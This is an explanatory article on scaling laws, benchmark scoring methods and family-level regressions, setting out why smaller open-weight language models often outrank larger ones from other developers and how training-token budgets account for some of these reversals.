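# Why parameter count does not predict benchmark rank among open-weight language models

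## What the models, their training data and the tests are

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing one token after another. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the trained network instead of keeping it on private servers, even if the training text isn't published.

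The figure most often given for an open-weight model is its parameter count, the number of values in the network that training adjusts. A model with "7B" in its name has seven billion of them. The count is a fair guide to quality among one developer's models, but when models come from different developers, a smaller one often beats a much larger one on standard tests.

### How developers build a model

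Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network a large body of text, the corpus, and adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss measures the model's error. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. The token budget is the number of tokens the model processes in pretraining, including repeats.

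Pretraining produces a base model, which can reliably do little besides continue text. Most developers then do post-training, which includes instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning. Post-training can raise test scores considerably without changing the parameter count, so studies of size and data usually compare base models. For example, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built a database of 92 open models for *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* and left out every fine-tuned or merged variant. A model family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer trains with largely the same recipe and data.

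Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains parallel blocks, called experts, and routes each token through only a few of them. In the model that *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes, each token goes to two experts. The total count covers all the parameters and determines how much memory the model needs. The active count covers only the parameters used for any one token and largely determines how much computation the model takes to run. EngGPT2-16B-A3B, which *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) evaluates, has 16 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, as its name indicates. Whether it counts as a small model depends on which count is used. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by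 excluding mixture-of-experts models.

Corpora differ as much as networks do. The data mix is the proportions of web text, code, books, reference works, academic text and synthetic text (text that a language model wrote or rewrote). MassiveText, the corpus behind the best-known scaling law, drew 45% of its tokens from one web collection and 10% from another, 30% from books, 10% from news, 4% from code and 1% from Wikipedia. Wikipedia is so small that, even at that share, a training run of 1.4 trillion tokens went through it more than three times. Curation is how a developer chooses and prepares the text, including removing duplicates and filtering out poor pages. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a corpus.

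### The scaling law

The belief that size predicts performance goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's width or depth mattered little. Developers responded by building larger and larger models.

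Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses, with N the parameter count and D the token budget:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

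All five constants are estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, α at 0.34, B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure, fitted the same formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% at a typical 100 billion tokens. Even in this better fit, the estimate of B is imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293.

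The form of the equation can also be improved. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the 2022 fitting approach as still widely used, but a different form in *Skaling* (2026) roughly halves the error inside the fitted range on one large set of runs. On the most distant extrapolations, it reduces the error only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.32.

With the refitted constants, a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.82 + 0.18 + 0.17 = 2.17. Ten times as many tokens would cut the last term to about 0.075 and the total to about 2.07, though this is an extrapolation because the original runs stopped at 500 billion tokens. The middle term would stay at 0.18, because only a larger network lowers it.

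Training a dense model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For each parameter and token, the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many operations. For a fixed compute budget, the best split between N and D is the one that minimises L. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio depends on the constants in the formula for L. With exponents near 0.35, the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recovers 20 to 1 only if B is about 2.85 times A. The ratio also takes only training compute into account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more tokens per parameter because a small model needs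 less compute to run. Two models of equal size can therefore have been trained on very different numbers of tokens.

The constants A, B, α, β and E describe one architecture trained on one corpus. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a web corpus, C4, and on GitHub code, and the best split between parameters and tokens hardly moved. The constants could still differ, because E is the unpredictability of a particular body of text and need not be the same for code as for news. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which higher-quality data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Liu and colleagues note that a trillion tokens would be useless if every one were the word "the".

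The condition roughly holds within a family, because the developer keeps the recipe and the corpus and changes the size, but it fails between families. Each family has its own five constants, which outsiders rarely know. Putting two families' N and D into one formula means assuming that their data and architectures are equally good.

### What the tests ask

Loss is a poor way to compare model families because each developer measures it on different text, often split into different tokens. Researchers therefore compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Six benchmarks recur in this literature.

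HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible endings. In one example, a woman chases a dog around outside, trying to bathe it, and in the right ending the dog gets wet and runs off again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and an automatic filter kept the ones that another model mistook for right ones.

WinoGrande, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), tests whether a model can choose which of two people or things fills a blank in a sentence. In one example, Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must choose which of them had less time to get ready for school.

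PIQA, by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), pairs a practical goal with two methods. In one example, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the methods are blowing into a tin can and blowing into a trash bag.

ARC (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) consists of school science questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13, such as which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it (luster). Its Challenge set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple methods, text search and word association, both got wrong. Most reported "ARC" scores are for this set.

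MMLU, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), has 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In one medical question, the model must identify the damaged vessel that explains a patient's results after thyroid surgery. MMLU tests stored knowledge far more than the commonsense tests do.

GSM8K, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), contains 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the model has to work out that each person gets six.

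| Test | Options | Chance level | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% |
| ARC | usually 4 | about 25% | – |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 34.5% (crowd workers), 89.8% (estimate for experts) |
| GSM8K | none, the model writes the answer | near 0% | – |

Chance level, the score expected from random guessing, differs between tests, so the same percentage can mean different things. Evaluators often rescale a score y with chance level b to (y − b)/(1 − b), so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. A raw 60% becomes 0.47 on HellaSwag and 0.20 on PIQA.

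### How a model gets its score

On GSM8K, the model writes out a solution and the evaluator checks the final number. Base models often fail to produce an answer in a usable form, so evaluators score the multiple-choice tests by log-likelihood. They compute the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and count the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method as the more common one in pretraining evaluation, and exact matching of written answers as standard after post-training.

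An option's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token lowers the sum, which favors short options. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual corrections, such as dividing the sum by the option's length in tokens or bytes. Every correction introduces some bias of its own. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, objects that dividing by characters shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" because "no" is shorter.

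Evaluators can also pose multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the cloze format, the model receives only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the answers as A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. Small base models often cannot connect a letter to an answer, so they can miss questions in the lettered format that they would get right in the cloze format. For the open model family OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the better of the two results for each model.

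Worked examples in the prompt also help. A 0-shot prompt contains only the question, while a 5-shot prompt first gives five solved questions, which show a base model what kind of continuation fits. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 37.7% on MMLU with no examples and 43.9% with up to five.

These choices can reorder models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six Norwegian models that had the same architecture and 2 billion parameters each but different training data. Two reasonable-looking 5-shot setups ranked the six in largely opposite orders, and the model that came first under one came last under the other. The setups differed in several respects, including the answer format, so the result does not show which difference caused the reversal. A small gap between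 two published scores therefore means little unless both come from the same setup.

### Which tests still tell models apart

None of the six tests distinguishes well between the strongest models of 2026. Two of the commonsense tests, PIQA and HellaSwag, already had this problem with large models by 2022. In a comparison that year by Hoffmann and colleagues, four models of 70 to 530 billion parameters scored between 81.0% and 82.0% on PIQA and between 78.9% and 80.8% on HellaSwag. Scores for three of the same models varied much more on MMLU, from 43.9% to 67.6%.

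The commonsense tests HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande now serve mainly to compare small or partly trained base models, which score well above chance but still short of the ceiling. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists WinoGrande scores of 66.6% for Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, 69.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 80.2% for the 70-billion one, and 87.5% for GPT-4. MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K remain in use for finished open models. The EngGPT2 evaluation of May 2026 includes all three, alongside AIME, a much harder mathematics competition for school students. However, continued use is weaker evidence that a test separates models than a wide spread of scores is, and GSM8K in particular is now easy for good post-trained models of modest size.

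### What rank means

A model's rank is its position in a set of models sorted by score on a named test, all run under the same setup. A model has no general rank apart from its ranks on particular tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open-weight models from six families on commonsense tests and on eight other tasks that require similar reasoning. A model's rank differed by six places on average between the two kinds of test. Averaging over many tests also gives a ranking, but the order depends on which tests the evaluator includes and how the evaluator rescales their scores.

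The scaling law predicts a model's loss from its parameter count N and training tokens D, and a lower loss usually brings higher test scores, so N and D seemed enough to predict rank. Early MMLU results seemed to support this, with every GPT-3 model up to 13 billion parameters scoring at chance and only the 175-billion-parameter model clearly above it. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own GSM8K results, a method they warned was naive, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters have since scored above 80%.

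Both regularities have weak points. Liu and colleagues note that some tasks are hard to predict from loss. When they fitted a scaling law to each test separately, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, appeared to follow a U-shaped curve. Predicting loss from N and D is reliable only if the models share an architecture and a training corpus, and that can't be assumed when comparing families.

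## How well size predicts scores within a family and across families

In February 2023, Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most of the tests it ran, including MMLU (46.9% to 43.9%). That October, Mistral AI reported that its 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, from Meta's next generation, on every benchmark in its comparison, including MMLU (60.1% to 55.6%). These are the two best-known reversals, cases in which a smaller model from one family outscores a larger model from another. All four models are now obsolete, and the first comparison was loose because Meta took GPT-3's scores from earlier publications. Newer models show the same pattern when tested under the same setup.

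Within a family, larger models generally score higher. In both the LLaMA and Llama 2 families, the larger models beat the smaller ones on MMLU.

### Commonsense judgments in six families

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) estimated the effect of size while giving each family its own baseline. The study used ratings of 4,407 short statements by 2,046 online workers, nearly all in the United States. About 23 workers rated each statement, saying whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. A model answers the same two questions. Its score is the geometric mean of the percentage of statements on which its own opinion matches the human majority's and the percentage on which it correctly predicts that majority. The score therefore measures agreement with a particular group of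 people, and a model can lose points by being right when the majority is wrong.

The study covered 35 instruction-tuned models. For the question of size the researchers kept 23 open-weight models from six families and fitted this regression:

score = a + u(family) + b · log10(N) + error

As before, N is the parameter count and a is the average baseline. The random intercept u(family) is the amount by which a family sits above or below that baseline. The slope b is the same for all six families, and its estimated value is 8.6 points per tenfold increase in size (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4, p = .002), or about 2.6 points per doubling.

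Models of equal size differed by much more than that. At 7 billion parameters, Falcon scored 66.3, Gemma 72.0, Llama 2 75.0, and Mistral and Qwen2 both 80.4. At 8.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a model would need to be about 44 times larger to gain the 14 points that separate Falcon from Mistral. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL, from 2022, also scored 80.4, slightly ahead of the 180-billion-parameter Falcon at 79.9.

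The slope depends heavily on Flan-T5, whose models range from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and score from 34.2 to 80.4 points. An ordinary least-squares fit to the published scores, with a separate intercept for each family, gives 9.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters with Flan-T5 and 5.7 without it. Gains can vary with size within a family, which a single slope doesn't show. Qwen2 gained 13.6 points between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters but only 0.7 between 7 and 72 billion. The regression also uses total parameter counts for mixture-of-experts models, so the largest Mistral model is counted at 141 billion parameters, though far fewer are active.

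Llama 2 is an exception to the rule that larger models in a family score higher. On yes-or-no questions about opinions, its chat models scored 75.0 at 7 billion parameters, 46.5 at 13 billion and 63.5 at 70 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the developer did not build the three uniformly, especially in their training data, but they have no direct evidence. They also report that the same models' scores rose with size on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, from 54.4% to 63.4% to 83.8%. The dip at 13 billion therefore more likely reflects how that model answers opinion questions than what it knows. With the same 5-shot setup, Mistral 7B scored 77.6% on OpenBookQA, 14 points above the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the smaller model's 2023 lead over the larger one holds there too.

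### Arithmetic reasoning in nine families

Tests with right answers give a clearer picture of the effect of size. The most systematic comparison is *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (October 2026), in which Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can change. They translated the templates into 15 languages, with native speakers checking the results, and generated 20 versions of each translated template, for 30,000 problems in total. A model that has memorised the answer to an original problem gains little, because the new version has a different answer. The arithmetic is as easy as in GSM8K, so the test mostly measures whether a model can understand a situation and put several steps in the right order.

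The researchers chose dense, instruction-tuned models to fill a grid of families and sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 15 languages, with the optional reasoning mode off. It leaves out models below 1 billion parameters.

| Family | 1–2B | 3–4B | 7–9B | 12–14B | 22–32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | – | 78.0 | 86.1 | – | 93.7 | – |
| Qwen3 | 57.4 | 80.7 | 85.1 | 89.4 | 90.9 | – |
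| Qwen2.5 | 19.6 | 52.7 | 73.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 19.5 | 72.3 | – | 88.0 | 91.1 | – |
| OLMo 3 | – | – | 51.9 | – | 74.7 | – |
| OLMo 2 | 8.6 | – | 26.1 | 43.4 | 59.6 | – |
| Granite 3.2 | 23.8 | – | 44.3 | – | – | – |
| EuroLLM | 0.4 | – | 43.9 | – | 51.0 | – |
| Apertus | – | – | 30.4 | – | – | 56.1 |

Within each family, scores rise with size. (The 0.4 for the smallest EuroLLM is an artefact, since that model usually ran past its token limit before finishing.) Across families, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters score anywhere from 26.1 to 86.1, and Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scores almost 25 points higher than Apertus with 70 billion. Sampling error on these averages is about 1.4 points, too small to explain these gaps.

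Enevoldsen and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds of a model solving a given problem, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Size was the strongest predictor, at 1.77 log-odds per standard deviation of log size. One standard deviation is about 1.9 doublings, so each doubling adds about 0.95 log-odds. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem would rise to about 72% if its size doubled, and one at 90% would rise to about 96%.

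The same regression estimates how much models differ after accounting for size. Families have a standard deviation of 1.31 log-odds around their common average, while individual models have a standard deviation of 0.73 around their family's line. A family one standard deviation above average therefore has an advantage equivalent to about 1.4 doublings in size, or 2.6 times as many parameters. The gap between the best and worst families is much larger than that. The size effect also doesn't depend on the strongest models scoring near 100%. When the researchers refitted the regression to the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, the size coefficient fell to 1.32 but remained large.

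Some of the gap between families depends on which languages are tested. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 are 22 points apart on the 15-language average, but in English they scored 91.8% and 92.1%. Other gaps remain even in English, where the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 70.5% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 90.1%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5.

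English also produced the grid's one clear case of size failing to predict scores within a family. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 22.7% in English, where the regression predicted 75%, and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 25.2%. The larger model averaged 58.5% on the same problems in the other 14 languages, so weak arithmetic probably doesn't explain its English score. The evaluation gives no credit for a correct number outside the requested answer box, so a formatting habit could produce a score this low.

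### Where size order breaks inside a family

Two other tests, less like the usual benchmarks, show how the within-family rule can weaken. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models predict the way groups of people answer questions, using 20 datasets of opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. A model receives a description of a group and estimates what share of its members would pick each option.

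The score compares the model's error with the error of a blind guess that gives every option the same share:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U is the even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, the even split is off by 0.20. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is off by 0.10 and scores 50. In practice, the researchers divide by the even split's average error over the whole dataset, which keeps the score stable on questions where people are evenly split. A model that does worse than the even split gets a negative score.

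In 12 pairwise significance tests within three instruction-tuned families, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the larger model scored higher in 11, each with p below 0.001. Llama 3.1, for example, scored −0.15 at 8 billion parameters, 16.56 at 70 billion and 28.40 at 405 billion. The exception was Gemma 3, where the 27-billion-parameter model scored 18.33 and the 12-billion one 18.62, a difference far from significant (p = 0.673). Across families, a smaller model can score higher than a much larger one. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored 20.75, about four points above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

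Size predicted scores less well among base models. Llama 3.1 scored 4.12 at 8 billion parameters and 1.21 at 70 billion, and Gemma 3 scored 7.66 at 12 billion and 5.53 at 27 billion. The Llama result may come from the setup, because Hu and colleagues stored the parameters of the 70-billion models in 4 bits each and those of smaller models in 8 bits to fit them onto one graphics card. In a separate check on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, using 4-bit instead of 16-bit storage raised the error from 0.262 to 0.272. An increase of that size lowers S by about three points, which is roughly the whole Llama gap. Storage can't explain the Gemma gap, because both Gemma models ran in 8 bits.

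The editorial benchmark of September 2026 is the weakest evidence of the four, though it appears to show the least connection between size and score. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, ran 20 open-weight models on a desktop workstation. The main task was to list every violation of a journal's rules in a manuscript that contained 40 planted violations. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss found 19 of them, and the 120-billion-parameter version found 16. Across ten measures from the eight tasks, the rank correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.19 to +0.13, which is essentially no relationship.

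This evidence has several limitations. The gpt-oss result is a gap of three violations in a single manuscript. The study measures size in gigabytes of stored weights, not parameters, so one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters appears three times, at 23, 38 and 71 gigabytes, depending on how many bits store each parameter. Ozaki also used each model's best score over all the prompts tried on it, and some models got more tries than others. In twelve of the 62 runs on the main task, the model found no violations, in several cases because it reached its token or time limit before answering.

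The task is also unusual because extra stored knowledge probably helps little with it. A 220-line program with no language model found 31 of the 40 violations using pattern matching and arithmetic, so most of the work is counting words, checking formats and following instructions across a long document. Size did matter somewhat at the top of the range. The largest model, at 81 gigabytes, found 36 violations, while a 17-gigabyte model found 33.

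### A worked example with two invented families

Larger models can score higher within every family even when the correlation between size and score is near zero across a mixed set of models. In an invented example, family P has models with 1, 7 and 30 billion parameters that score 40, 50 and 57 on a test. Family Q has models with 1, 4 and 9 billion parameters that score 58, 66 and 71.

Fitting one line through all six models, with size alone as the predictor, gives

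score = 52.0 + 7.7 · log10(N)

where N is in billions. Giving each family its own starting point, but keeping one slope, gives

score = 39.6 + 12.1 · log10(N) for P

score = 58.7 + 12.1 · log10(N) for Q

| Model (invented) | Score | Fit from size alone | Fit from size and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, 1B | 40 | 52.0 | 39.6 |
| P, 7B | 50 | 58.5 | 49.9 |
| P, 30B | 57 | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Q, 1B | 58 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
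| Q, 4B | 66 | 56.7 | 66.0 |
| Q, 9B | 71 | 59.4 | 70.3 |

Size alone accounts for about 16% of the variation in scores (R² ≈ 0.16), while size and family together account for about 99.8% (R² ≈ 0.998). Within each family, a bigger model always scores higher than a smaller one. But the largest P model scores below the smallest Q model, and the rank correlation between size and score across all six models is only 0.29.

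The gap between the two lines is about 19.1 points, and the slope is 12.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Dividing the gap by the slope gives about 1.57, and 10 to the power of 1.57 is about 37. A P model would therefore need about 37 times as many parameters as a Q model to match its score, assuming P's line continued past its largest member.

Leaving out the family also distorts the estimated effect of size. The single line has a slope of 7.7, while the true within-family slope is 12.1, because the weaker family has the larger models. If Q had the larger models, the single line would be too steep. A ranking of many open models by parameter count mixes the effects of size and family in proportions that depend on which developers released large models.

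Real scores don't fall this neatly onto parallel lines, and six points are easy to fit with three constants. For the 23 models in the commonsense study, an ordinary least-squares fit on log size alone accounts for about 32% of the variation in scores. Adding a separate intercept for each family raises this to about 57%. Much of the remaining variation comes from the uneven scores of Llama 2 and the steep gains of Flan-T5 at small sizes.

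### What a family label stands for

The slope of score against size is cleaner within a family because the recipe and the corpus stay fixed, and size is the main thing that changes. Scaling laws work best inside one family for the same reason. But developers sometimes train larger members on more tokens, and post-training can go better at one size than at another. In the *SIMBENCH* results, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 13.83 as a base model, −20.54 after a first round of instruction tuning and 9.59 in its final instruction-tuned form. This kind of noise is one reason to trust a slope estimated over several families more than a comparison of two models.

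The family term in a regression combines all the differences between developers into one number, which can predict the score of a developer's next model well without identifying what made the family strong or weak. Enevoldsen and colleagues say their family term covers the pretraining corpus, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the post-training recipe together. It also includes the effect of release date. At 7 billion parameters, OLMo 3 scores almost twice as high on their test as the earlier OLMo 2 (51.9 against 26.1), but one can't tell from the family label whether newer data, more tokens or better post-training caused the gain.

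Their figures on language show how hard it is to work out what lies behind the family label, even when the developer publishes its data. English makes up about 90% of the pretraining data for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, half for EuroLLM and 40% for Apertus. On average, the OLMo 2 models did 41.7 points better in English than in the other languages, the OLMo 3 models 25.0 points better and the EuroLLM models 7.0 points better, while the Apertus models did 20.7 points worse. Some of this is surely a direct effect of the data mix, but OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have similar shares of English and quite different gaps, and the researchers warn that post-training and release date also differ between the families.

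One way to explain more of the variation in scores is to add measured properties of each model to the regression. The obvious one to add is the number of training tokens. With the database of 92 base models that Liu and colleagues built, it is possible to account for both parameters and tokens and then measure how much more of the variation family explains.

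## The case that training tokens explain the reversals

The scaling law has two inputs, parameter count and the number of training tokens. Model names don't show the token count, and some developers never publish it. The simplest explanation for the reversals is that developers trained the smaller models on many more tokens than the larger ones they beat, so anyone who knew both numbers for each model would have expected the result.

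Before 2022, the largest models were trained on very few tokens for their size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts GPT-3 at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM at 1.44, close to the ratio recommended by the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. That ratio was too low. Kaplan and colleagues had worked out the best split between parameters and tokens from the early part of training runs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this biased the result toward large models with short runs. Following the 2022 law instead matches the loss of a PaLM-scale model with about a quarter of the compute.

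Hoffmann and colleagues tested this directly at DeepMind, which had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters (70 billion), on four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and averaged 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher. Because DeepMind built both models, their training recipes differ less than those of two models from rival companies would. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024, the formula also predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher (about 1.97 versus 1.99).

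### MMLU against size and against compute

In April 2024 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the same argument about open models in *The end of the “best open LLM”*. Lambert plotted each model's MMLU score against its total parameter count, but the chart showed little because the models bunch at a few popular sizes. When Lambert plotted scores against training compute instead, the two generations of Llama models followed a much tighter trend. Lambert concluded that most of the gains in open models over the previous year and a half had come from more compute. Lambert also considered open models "undertrained". Many had been trained on only two or three trillion tokens, and the only one with a confirmed large token count was Databricks's DBRX, with 12 trillion.

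Mistral had not published token counts, so Lambert assumed 10 trillion for its models in the chart, based on a rumor. The guess matters for Mixtral, which has 13 billion active parameters and scored about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. If Mixtral had 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × 13 billion × 10 trillion = 7.8 × 10^23 operations. Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10^23. The two models would then have similar compute and similar scores, as the token account predicts. If Mixtral also had 2 trillion tokens, it used less than a fifth of Llama 2 70B's compute and sits far above the trend. Lambert thought this unlikely, but he was assuming the trend that the chart was supposed to test.

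Compute is also an imprecise measure because it multiplies parameter count by training tokens, which affect loss differently. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion use the same compute, but their predicted losses under the 2024 constants are 2.04 and 1.98. In the same post, open models from 2024 also scored higher on MMLU than those from 2023 at the same compute, so developers had improved something other than parameter count and training tokens.

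### Token budgets in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since raised their budgets a great deal. The table gives published figures for eight open-weight models.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Alibaba | 2025 | 0.6B | 36T | 60,000 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face | 2025 | 3B | 11.2T | 3,700 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 2025 | 1B | 2T | 2,000 |
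| Olmicro 2.7B | Ai2 | 2026 | 2.7B | 5.27T | 1,950 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 2025 | 32B | 36T | 1,125 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 2025 | 27B | 14T | 519 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Ai2 | 2025 | 32B | 5.9T | 184 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 744B total, 40B active | 28.5T | 38 total, 713 active |

The compute-optimal ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and every dense model in the table has at least nine times that. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, and it looks either modestly or heavily trained depending on whether one counts total or active parameters. The 2022 runs used dense models, so the formula doesn't specify which count to use.

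Equal token counts don't always mean equal training. The small Gemma 3 models were trained partly by distillation, which means copying a larger model's predictions, so their token counts understate how much information they received. Ai2 reached 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B by going through the corpus one and a half times, and the formula counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. Several well-known models, including Mistral Large 2 and Cohere's Command R+, have no published token count, so outsiders can't check the token explanation against them.

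Developers go so far past 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. A 7-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23 operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 72 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, lowering the predicted loss under the 2024 constants from 2.03 to 1.97. But the larger model would need ten times as much memory, and ten times as much computation per token, to run. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) uses the term "inference-optimal" for small models with extra training, and credits Meta's LLaMA team with shifting attention to the running cost. Open-weight developers have a further incentive, since they pay for the training while their users pay for much of the running.

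Many families also use the same number of training tokens for every size, or nearly the same. Alibaba trained all the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Ai2 trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on up to 5 trillion, according to its *OLMo 2* page, and the 32-billion one on up to 6 trillion. A corpus only has to be prepared once, so there is little reason to stop training a small model partway through it. Training the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the whole corpus takes about 2% as much compute as training the 32-billion one.

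A shared token budget helps explain why size orders models so well within a family. If every model has the same D, B/D^β is also the same, and their predicted losses differ only through A/N^α. Google instead trained larger Gemma 3 models on more tokens, with 2 trillion at 1 billion parameters, 4 trillion at 4 billion, 12 trillion at 12 billion and 14 trillion at 27 billion. The steep rise in Gemma 3's scores between 1 and 4 billion parameters therefore reflects extra tokens as well as extra size.

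### A 7B model against a 13B model

Take a 7-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion training tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model with 2 trillion. The larger one matches Llama 2 13B, and 15 trillion is an ordinary budget for a small model today. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the formula gives

7B: 1.690 + 0.183 + 0.084 = 1.957

13B: 1.690 + 0.148 + 0.148 = 1.986

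The smaller model's loss is lower by 0.029, so it gives the correct token a probability about 3% higher, in relative terms, on a typical prediction. It would match the 13B model's loss at about 5.2 trillion training tokens and have the lower loss beyond that. The token explanation is most persuasive here because the reversal follows from the arithmetic, without any assumption about data quality.

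With the 2024 constants, the result is different:

7B: 1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.0316 = 2.0303

13B: 1.8172 + 0.1464 + 0.0660 = 2.0296

The reversal now disappears, with the larger model ahead by less than 0.001. The 7B model would need about 16 trillion tokens to catch up. The unrounded 2022 constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source files, give a result in between.

| Constants | Loss, 7B with 15T tokens | Loss, 13B with 2T tokens | Tokens the 7B needs to draw level |
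|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.957 | 1.986 | 5.2T |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.952 | 1.973 | 6.2T |
| 2024 refit | 2.030 | 2.030 | 16T |

Losses from different rows aren't comparable, because each fit has its own E.

Having 7 billion parameters instead of 13 billion adds about 0.035 to the loss under both the published constants and the refit. Going from 2 to 15 trillion training tokens lowers the loss by 0.064 under the published constants but by only 0.034 under the refit. The refit has a larger exponent β, so its data term shrinks faster and little of it is left by 2 trillion tokens.

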